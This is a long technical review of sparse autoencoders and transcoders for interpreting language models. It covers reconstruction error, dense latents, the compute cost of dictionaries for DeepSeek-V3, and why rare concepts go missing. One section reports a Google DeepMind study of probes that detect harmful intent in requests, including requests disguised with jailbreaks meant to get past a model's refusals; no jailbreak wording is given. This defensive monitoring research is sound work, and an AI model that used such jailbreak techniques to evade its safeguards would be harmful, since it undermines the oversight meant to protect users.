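To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial shapes. Hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres absorbed at least 10,000 latents without levelling off. When the feature's strength varied as well as its position, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions the feature occupies, as expected if the dictionary had learned two opposite directions along each axis. For a circle, four latents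 with at most two active at once reconstruct every point exactly. A likely reason is that a latent switches on when a dot product passes a threshold, so it cannot distinguish a weak feature pointing along its direction from a strong one pointing off to the side. Real features vary in strength, which Michaud and colleagues call probably the best argument against the danger of features absorbing ever more latents.

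Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None assigned a compact group of latents to a curve. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, and so were active every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than it has dimensions, and many of them overlapped. These SAEs reconstruct activations well, so this is mostly a problem for people who interpret latents one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues also grouped latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, which they call a workaround. This recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

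Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not imply a permanent error. On a circle, the unexplained share falls roughly as 3.3/n², where n is the number of latents, so enough latents can make it arbitrarily small. The decline is much slower for curved features with many dimensions. With one active latent, the unexplained share on a D-dimensional surface falls roughly as n^(−2/D), so for D = 10 a tenfold increase in latents removes only about 37% of it. Over the range of sizes that researchers have tried, such a slow decline could easily be mistaken for a constant.

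### Dense features

SAEs assume that features are sparse, but some of what a model represents is relevant to almost every token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were a by-product of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

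Many of these dense latents have identifiable functions. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, some promote or suppress all words with a given first letter, and one pair affects how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Most come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent's activation cannot be negative and the dictionary needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. On nearly every token, each dense property uses one of the few latents allowed to be active, which leaves fewer for everything else.

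This shows that dense structure exists, but the dictionary learned these latents, so they are not the missing part. The evidence for a component too dense to learn is indirect. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on pure Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. As the number of latents grew, the error fell with an exponent of about 0.04 on the noise, against 0.26 on the real activations. A tenfold increase in latents would remove about 9% of the error on noise and 45% on GPT-2, so a noise-like component in the activations would look very much like a floor on the error.

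Allowing more latents to be active reduces the error, and Engels and colleagues found that it shrinks r too. But when Gao and colleagues allowed as many as 512 active latents for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the dictionaries contained many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret.

### Artefacts of training

Part of the error may come from how dictionaries are trained. The penalty on the size of latents' values lowers those values even when the direction is right, an effect called shrinkage. Newer designs avoid most of it, yet the Gemma reconstructions are still about 10% shorter than the activations. Shrinkage doesn't account for all of this gap, since any reconstruction that omits part of a vector tends to be shorter than the vector. Engels and colleagues also found that Bx does more than correct for shrinkage. If that were all it did, Bx would point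 the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but they measured about 0.5.

The encoder may also contribute to the error, because it has to choose the active latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This lowered the FVU by 3% to 5% and left r almost unchanged, so better encoding of the same directions would not remove much of the error.

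The directions may be wrong too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers knew the true directions and the dictionary could represent the data exactly. The SAEs' directions had an average similarity of 0.365 to 0.469 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, and transcoders did better on every measure. Changing the objective can alter what a dictionary learns while barely changing the error. When Delisle and Tan penalized the size of latents' values in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, but the error outside the direction dominated by massive activations fell only from 13.94% to 13.87%.

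### Whether the missing part matters

Engels and colleagues split the reconstruction error into a part that is linear in the activation (Bx) and a remainder (r), then added one or the other back to the reconstruction before running the rest of Gemma 2 9B. Each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so r is not harmless noise. Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee had reported that reconstruction errors hurt predictions more than random changes of the same length. Two follow-up studies found no such gap when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another, which suggests that the errors lie in directions the model uses.

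Among dictionaries of similar quality, though, the FVU barely correlates with how well the latents predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B on three simple tasks, using two measures of error in predicting the joint effect of several latents. The correlations between these measures and the FVU ranged from −0.11 to 0.03.

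### What reduces the error

If the aim is to preserve the model's behaviour, the obvious step is to train for it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an SAE in the usual way and then changes the objective for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and α (unrelated to the exponent above) keeps the two terms equal in size. In Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this method cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. Training on such an objective from start to finish gives similar gains but takes about four times the computation. The objective may help by making the dictionary ignore directions that vary a lot but have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues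 describe a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary covered it with 593 latents, while one trained on the output loss used two.

Karvonen also tried small linear corrections placed after the SAE's encoder, which gave about 60% of the same gain. Adding them to the new training gave almost no further gain, so both methods probably fix the same easily corrected error and leave the rest. On other tests, some SAEs did better at matching single latents to named concepts but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

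Delisle and Tan's bypass, which carries the dominant direction around the dictionary, reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44% at the same sparsity. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) goes further and adds a full linear path to a transcoder:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ + Sx

Here σ keeps only the largest latents, and S is a matrix that acts directly on the input. In Pythia-160M, adding S to make a "skip transcoder" improved the approximation of the MLP block without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that adding S fixes this. But the interpretability scores cover only the latents. S would have about 51 million entries at DeepSeek-V3's width, and interpreting it was left to future work, so some of the error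 has moved into a matrix that nobody has explained.

Other changes have produced smaller gains, or gains that are weaker evidence of better understanding. Engels and colleagues could predict 6% to 10% of one dictionary's error from the outputs of dictionaries for the components just before it, which may help with tracing circuits. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the function that switches latents on and off and reports better reconstruction, but its developers don't claim that the latents become easier to interpret.

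## What does it cost to train feature dictionaries for a very large model?

The compute needed to train feature dictionaries depends mostly on how many latents they have. For DeepSeek-V3, the 671-billion-parameter example model, dictionaries as small as most public ones would take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. Dictionaries large enough to hold every feature could take over a hundred times as much compute as the model did. Nobody knows where in this range a useful dictionary falls, because nobody knows how many features such a model has.

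### The arithmetic for one model

An SAE consists almost entirely of two matrices, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and each holds one number for every pair of latent and activation dimension. With 16 million latents and DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, that makes

2 × 16,000,000 × 7,168 ≈ 229 billion weights

for a single layer, about a third of the model's parameter count. Dictionaries for all 61 layers would have 14 trillion weights, 21 times as many as the model. Training needs still more memory, because the usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two further numbers for every weight. At 32 bits per number, one layer's dictionary takes up about 2.75 terabytes, or the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each.

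The encoder finds the active latents on a token by taking the dot product of the activation with each of its 16 million input vectors, which requires about 115 billion multiplications. The model needs about 37 billion multiplications per token, roughly one per active parameter. Running the encoder for one layer therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the whole model.

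A plain training step computes over all the latents about six times: once in the encoder, once in the decoder, and four times for the gradients, which determine how the weights change. Only the encoder's pass needs all the latents, while the rest need only the active ones, perhaps a hundred out of 16 million. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues used sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip the inactive latents without changing the results. They put the theoretical reduction in computation at up to six times. It can't be larger because finding the active latents requires checking all of them.

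DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A training step takes about three times as much compute as just running the model, so the total was about 1.6 × 10²⁴ multiplications. The table compares the compute needed to train the dictionaries with that total. It assumes sparse kernels and 40 billion tokens per dictionary, the number OpenAI used to train a 16-million-latent dictionary on one layer of GPT-4.

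| Cost of 16-million-latent dictionaries for DeepSeek-V3 | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 229 billion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute, as a share of the model's own | 0.28% | 17% |
| Compute for running the model to collect activations | up to 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Disk space for the activations, at 32 bits | 1.1 petabytes | 70 petabytes |

Without sparse kernels, the 17% would be about 100%. These estimates count only multiplications and leave out the time chips spend exchanging data. That time matters because a dictionary has too few layers to divide among chips the way developers divide a language model's layers. OpenAI split its GPT-4 dictionary into 512 pieces. Forty billion tokens is also on the low side, since OpenAI didn't have enough compute to keep training that dictionary until it stopped improving.

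Running the model takes comparatively little compute because one pass produces the activations of every layer. But to use a single pass, researchers have to train all 61 dictionaries at once or store the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored them when they built *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's first public collection of dictionaries. The activations for eight billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes, and those for the whole project filled about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes).

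By one calculation, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them a second time. Researchers can also reuse stored activations to retrain a dictionary with a different sparsity setting. Generating activations during training makes more sense for a team that knows its settings in advance or is short of disk space. Stored activations also require fast disks, because training a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B takes more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep the chips busy.

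### Labelling and checking the latents

Sixteen million latents at each of 61 layers is nearly a billion latents, and each needs a description before anyone can use it. Researchers have a language model read passages that activate each latent and write a short label. At 5,000 tokens per latent, the language model reads 4.9 trillion tokens, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. If the language model is the size of DeepSeek-V3, this takes about 11% of the compute of the original training. At one dollar per million tokens, it costs about five million dollars.

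In practice, researchers label only a sample of a dictionary's latents. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about a million latents each on three of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. To find out what each expert at one layer does, they had GPT-5.5 label up to 2,000 of the latents that expert drives. The layer has 128 experts, so they labeled at most 256,000 latents, about a quarter of that layer's dictionary.

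Checking an explanation of a latent costs more than writing one. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because the scoring method mostly rewarded covering the cases where the latent is active and hardly penalized covering others. This happens more often in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. Having GPT-4 predict where a latent should be inactive would catch the mistake, but Gao and colleagues found this extremely expensive. They used a cheaper method that describes latents as short token patterns, but it can capture only very simple ones.

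Testing whole dictionaries also takes compute. According to published figures collected by Shi and colleagues, a standard set of eight tests takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a dictionary with only 16,000 latents. An audit of those tests used 500 to 650 H100 hours for evaluation and about 84 for training the dictionaries.

### How fast the cost grows

Gao and colleagues trained many dictionaries on GPT-4 and on smaller models of the same design. The number of tokens needed to train a dictionary until it stopped improving grew as m^0.65, where m is the number of latents. The compute per token grows in proportion to m, so the total compute grows as m^1.65. Doubling the number of latents roughly triples the compute, and ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much.

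The same experiments gave a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, with k latents active on each token:

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k · ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 128 active latents, going from one million latents to 16 million lowers the unexplained share from about 28% to 23% and takes about a hundred times the compute. About 18 percentage points of the unexplained share come from the second exponential, which does not depend on the number of latents, m.

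With the number of active latents held fixed, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The exponent of 0.65 also can't hold indefinitely. On average, each latent is active on a fraction k/m of the tokens, so if the number of tokens grows more slowly than m, each latent gets fewer and fewer training examples. Eventually the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to m, and the compute then grows as m².

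In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described Anthropic's dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which had up to 34 million latents. They thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and that this approach "won't be tenable" without far more efficient algorithms.

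This is compatible with the 17% in the table, which is for 16 million latents per layer, because their statement is about complete dictionaries. According to a reader's reply to the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's rule of thumb is that finding a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens takes about a billion latents. For DeepSeek-V3, a billion latents would need 7.2 trillion multiplications per token. If the training data grows as m^0.65, where m is the number of latents, it would increase from 40 billion tokens to about 590 billion. Training a dictionary for one layer would then take 2.6 times the compute used to train the model, and dictionaries for all 61 layers would take about 156 times. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 590 times in the data. These estimates extrapolate OpenAI's exponent to dictionaries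 about 60 times larger than its largest, so only their order of magnitude is informative.

### The public collections

Companies with their own large models have tended to build one very large dictionary at one layer, while the public collections cover every layer with small ones. Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The 400 together have about 30 million latents, fewer than Anthropic's largest dictionary for a single layer of Sonnet. At the published speed, training one medium-sized dictionary on eight billion tokens takes only about a day on eight of Google's older TPU chips.

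| Collection | Models | Layers | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | All for the two smaller models, three for the largest | 16,000 to 131,000 at most layers, up to 1 million at three |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | 16,000 and 256,000, up to 1 million at four layers |
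| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen models, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion dictionary parameters for Gemma Scope 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders and SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. It includes cross-layer transcoders, whose decoders grow with the square of the number of layers, for only the two smallest models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers only the residual stream, mostly of base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. Both Gemma Scope collections and Qwen-Scope were trained on their companies' private text, which makes the results hard to reproduce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents dictionaries trained on public text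 for the chat versions of Qwen3, but only for models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The largest model in any of these collections has 35 billion parameters, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3's size. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same size and design as DeepSeek-V3, but they cover only one of its 61 layers.

Compute alone doesn't explain why the public collections stop there. Most of Qwen-Scope's dictionaries have 16 latents per activation dimension. At that ratio, dictionaries for DeepSeek-V3 would have about 115,000 latents per layer and a total of 100 billion weights. Training them on eight billion tokens would take about 0.02% of the model's training compute, and storing the activations would take about 14 petabytes, much less than Google used for Gemma Scope 2. However, just running DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion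 parameters, takes a large machine. By OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, dictionaries of this size with 128 active latents would also leave about a third of the variance unexplained.

### Cheaper ways to train

Some of the compute used to train early dictionaries was wasted on dead latents. In Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents in tests without countermeasures. They cut the share to 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The extra term adds only about 10% to the compute. The count of dead latents isn't fully reliable, though, since a latent for a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would usually look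 dead in a sample of 10 million.

Both the OpenAI and the Anthropic researchers also proposed a mixture-of-experts design, which the Switch SAE adopted in 2024. A router sends each activation to one of many small dictionaries, and the encoder computes only that dictionary's latents. With 16 million latents divided among 128 small dictionaries, the encoder's work on DeepSeek-V3 falls from 115 billion multiplications per token to about 0.9 billion. The 229 billion weights still take up as much memory as before. A feature that occurs in activations sent to several small dictionaries also needs a latent in each, so the full dictionary covers fewer features than its size suggests.

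Nested dictionaries, or Matryoshka SAEs, save money for researchers who want several dictionary sizes, because one training run produces them all. Training requires the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activation reasonably well alone, then the first few tens of thousands, and so on up to the full set. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries this way and used the leading latents as an inexpensive starting point for the multi-layer versions. The extra requirement cannot improve the best possible reconstruction at full size and may worsen it. Shi and colleagues add that the training imposes the hierarchy of general and specific latents, so finding that hierarchy in the dictionary is not evidence that the model uses it.

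Researchers can also reduce compute by covering less of the model. Most of the million-latent dictionaries cover three or four layers, and Anthropic picked the middle layer of Sonnet because it expected abstract features there. The residual stream is also narrower than an MLP block's neurons, so studying it takes less compute. But a dictionary trained on one layer misses anything the model computes only in later layers. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that many features are spread over several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer would capture each of them only partially.

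Restricting the topic saves more. In the same LessWrong reply, the reader reports training a dictionary only on chess data, with a small model adapted to chess, and finding only chess features. The reader expects a dictionary trained on code to find only code features, and advises training on many texts that contain the features one cares about. This works well if researchers know what they want to find. But Templeton and colleagues say a main advantage of dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, such as the "internal conflict" latent they came across while studying deception. A dictionary limited to known dangers mostly loses this advantage, and methods that search for one named concept take even less compute.

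### When the model changes

Developers keep training a model after its first training run, to turn it into a chat assistant and later to update it. Training new dictionaries after each change would repeat the cost, but the evidence so far suggests that this isn't necessary after ordinary chat training. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 has a version for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues made these by collecting the chat models' answers to prompts from public datasets and continuing to train the existing dictionaries on the activations. This converged faster than training new ones from scratch. They also point to earlier DeepMind work in which most latents did not need replacing, and reconstruction and interpretability held up.

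Continuing from an old dictionary also reduces the labeling work, since a latent whose direction has hardly moved can probably keep its description. Training from scratch changes the order of the latents, although researchers can match many of them to their old counterparts afterwards. Shi and colleagues describe a test with two small GPT-2 dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starts, in which 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other.

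These results come from chat training on models with at most 27 billion parameters. The leading models now go through long reinforcement learning that gives them new abilities. A dictionary could reconstruct nearly all of such a model's activations and still have no latents for the new behaviour, which may be what safety researchers want to examine. Training the dictionary further can add those latents only if the new data contains enough of the behaviour. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, the old dictionary is useless even if the design is identical, because each training run arranges its features along different directions.

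## Which concepts do feature dictionaries miss?

Feature dictionaries mostly miss rare concepts. A latent that captures a concept lowers the average reconstruction error by roughly

p · s

where p is the share of tokens on which the concept is active and s is the squared length of what it adds to the activation there. If one concept occurs on every thousandth token and another on every ten-millionth, a latent for the common one reduces the error 10,000 times as much. A longer contribution can't make up such a gap, because the whole activation is not nearly that long. A dictionary with a limited number of latents therefore does best by covering common concepts, however much a rare one matters when it does occur.

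### The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. The dictionary with 34 million latents covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all and name tens of streets in many of them.

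Scaling Monosemanticity tested whether three dictionaries had latents for 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. This held for all three dictionaries, and the threshold was similar across categories. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly rarer than one in 12 million tokens. Its other 22 million latents were dead and did not add coverage.

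The frequencies are approximate because the researchers counted a name by searching for it between two spaces, which overcounts names with other meanings, like "lead". They trained the dictionary on much the same mix of text as Sonnet, so they couldn't tell whether a concept lacked a latent because it was rare in the dictionary's training text or because it was rare in Sonnet's. The test may also have missed active latents outside the top five.

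The reconstruction may still preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York State", which together pick out New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for New York City would not find a latent for it.

Larger dictionaries also use some of their extra latents to split concepts that smaller dictionaries already cover. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Other extra latents covered new concepts. One group, for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

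Rarity causes the same problem with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests a dictionary on bird photographs labelled with attributes. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the dictionary learned no latent for them. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed purple underparts.

### A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

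Suppose a concept, such as a small village, occurs once in a billion tokens, and researchers train a dictionary with 12 million live latents on ten billion tokens. The village would appear about 14,800 times in DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, which is plenty for a model to learn something about it, but only about ten times in the dictionary's training data. A concept at the threshold, one in 12 million tokens, would appear about 830 times in the same data.

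With 4,096 tokens per step, the village would appear in only ten of the 2.4 million training steps. If a latent began to respond to the village, the next example would come a billion tokens later, on average. Training methods that revive dead latents would probably repurpose the latent long before then.

By the 1/N rule, covering the village would take about a billion live latents, 83 times as many. If each concept needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues assume, the training data would also grow 83-fold, to 830 billion tokens, and the compute for a single layer would grow about 7,000-fold.

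### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers also test feature dictionaries on artificial activations built from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 3,200 equally common features. One design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them, while three others recovered almost none.

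They then made the feature frequencies uneven, as in real text. The most common features were active on about one sample in 16 and the least common on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

A dictionary can score so well while missing so many features because the feature frequencies are skewed. In this set-up, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Finding the remaining 57% would barely change the error.

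*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some are active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The dictionaries had 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features could have a latent to themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

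They measured how well each latent detects its closest feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The best design reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. The F1 score covers only features that some latent matches, so it measures how accurately the latents detect those features, not how many features are missing.

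Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the imperfect latents here to the dictionaries' designs and training. A shortage of examples can't explain them, because even the rarest features were active on about one sample in 2,000, or roughly 100,000 times during training. They also rule out the objection that real features may not be single directions, since they built theirs to be single directions.

Other results suggest that better training can recover more. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of how many features there were and how unequal their frequencies were. Ordinary designs did worse as either increased. Even with equal frequencies, the average similarity between TopK's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288, so crowding hurts recovery, not just rarity. When they replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation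 for every activation, they recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings.

A more elaborate encoder isn't always better, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an encoder that picks latents one at a time. It reconstructed the activations best but learned worse latents, because it exploited chance overlaps between features. Choi and colleagues' test is easier in one respect, because their artificial features occur independently of each other.

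In ordinary training, a direction moves towards a feature only when the feature is active, so rare features are learned slowly. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) rescale the updates to compensate, and prove that rare and common features then have the same local learning rate.

On Gemma 2 2B, their dictionary with 524,000 latents detected concepts as well as Google's public dictionaries after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Google's. Scores for their design also kept rising with dictionary size, while those of the other designs levelled off. The design makes better use of each example but doesn't supply more examples, and 6 million tokens would almost certainly not mention the village.

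### The harmful-intent experiment

Feature dictionaries may have trouble capturing a concept that matters for safety even if it isn't rare. The concept may be broad, like harmful intent, which can appear in requests that have almost no wording in common. Or it may concern how people talk to a chatbot, and so hardly occur in ordinary web text.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model would have refused it. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and turned others into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many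 words the text contained.

The main test used 3,850 unfamiliar examples: requests from other collections, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and new harmless tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014.

The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations at layer 20. The researchers compared it with classifiers that could use only one or a few latents. They expected the restricted classifiers to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

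The linear probe instead generalized better than the classifiers built from dictionary latents. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar data, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set.

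Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction, which lets the probe use every latent at once. On familiar data, its AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's. On unfamiliar data, it was 0.048 lower. There, the reconstruction probe wrongly ranked about one in 20 pairs of positive and negative examples, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The dictionary had therefore dropped some of the information that makes the ordinary probe reliable on new data.

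The researchers suspected that missing chat data was the cause, because the original dictionaries were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap between the latent classifiers and the linear probe, but the loss on the reconstruction fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. They then added the requests from their own experiment to the dictionary's training data, in some cases after resetting some latents so they could learn something new. Neither change made a significant difference, though the measurements were noisy. This suggests that the rarity of such requests in the training data was not the whole problem.

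Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and guess that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The dictionary may lack some of the directions involved, or have latents that match them only loosely. It may also represent misleading cues just as well as real ones, which would leave a classifier no basis for favoring the real ones.

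Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the few-latent test is weak evidence of whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that do better on new data, because the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, answered that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but a clear gap means the dictionary failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the dictionary is bad. Marks's objection seems right about the classifiers limited to a few latents, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the full reconstruction, which had no such limit and still lost accuracy.

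### Dictionaries for one topic

To capture concepts that are rare in general text, researchers can train dictionaries on text where those concepts are common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens of physics text to search a large web corpus for similar passages, then continued training an existing 16,384-latent dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B on the 13.9 million tokens they collected. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially on physics text in a different format.

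They also changed the objective for the extra training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, but they used a tilted loss,

(1/t) · log( average of e^(t·L) )

where L is the loss on one example and t is a positive number. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but with t = 5 the tilted loss is about 2.86. The larger t is, the closer the result gets to the worst loss, so the dictionary can't ignore a rare example that it reconstructs badly. The cost is that the latents become less specific.

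The specialised dictionary's latents covered a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than those of a dictionary given extra training on the general corpus. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, a very small model, the researchers used latents to remove gender cues from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. With specialised dictionaries, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose by 12.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Marks points out, deleting gendered words also works well on this task.

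Topic selection would help a dictionary learn a feature for the village, but only if the search covers enough text. Collecting the village's ten mentions from ten billion tokens into a 10-million-token training set makes it a thousand times more frequent, but there are still only ten examples. A search of all 14.8 trillion tokens could find thousands. This would take little compute, because the model has to run only on the passages that the search returns. But the researchers must know what to search for.

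### Detecting known concepts or discovering unknown ones

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of test uses dictionaries for the wrong task. When someone has already named the concept, as in detecting harmful intent, a probe is hard to beat because it learns from labelled examples and the dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They think dictionaries are better at tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as discovering what makes people click on a headline.

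The evidence on detection fits their account. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on dictionary latents occasionally did better than ordinary methods, but adding them to the best ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Goodfire, which develops dictionary-based tools commercially, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and data much like the training data. But Google DeepMind designed its test around unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues also tried scarce data and wrong labels.

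Dictionaries did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this accidental clue, which also made the comparison fairer to the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without a dictionary, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

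Missing concepts are a bigger problem when feature dictionaries are used to discover unknown concepts. If a dictionary has no latent for a known concept, researchers can train a probe for it instead, but they can't do this for a concept they haven't identified.

### Could anyone show that nothing important is missing?

A dictionary can have a low reconstruction error and still miss rare concepts, because a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on the average. The usual quality scores can't reveal missing concepts either. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B whose directions or activation patterns stayed at, or near, their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. Checking a dictionary against a list of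 named concepts, as with the London boroughs, can reveal gaps, but only for concepts on the list.

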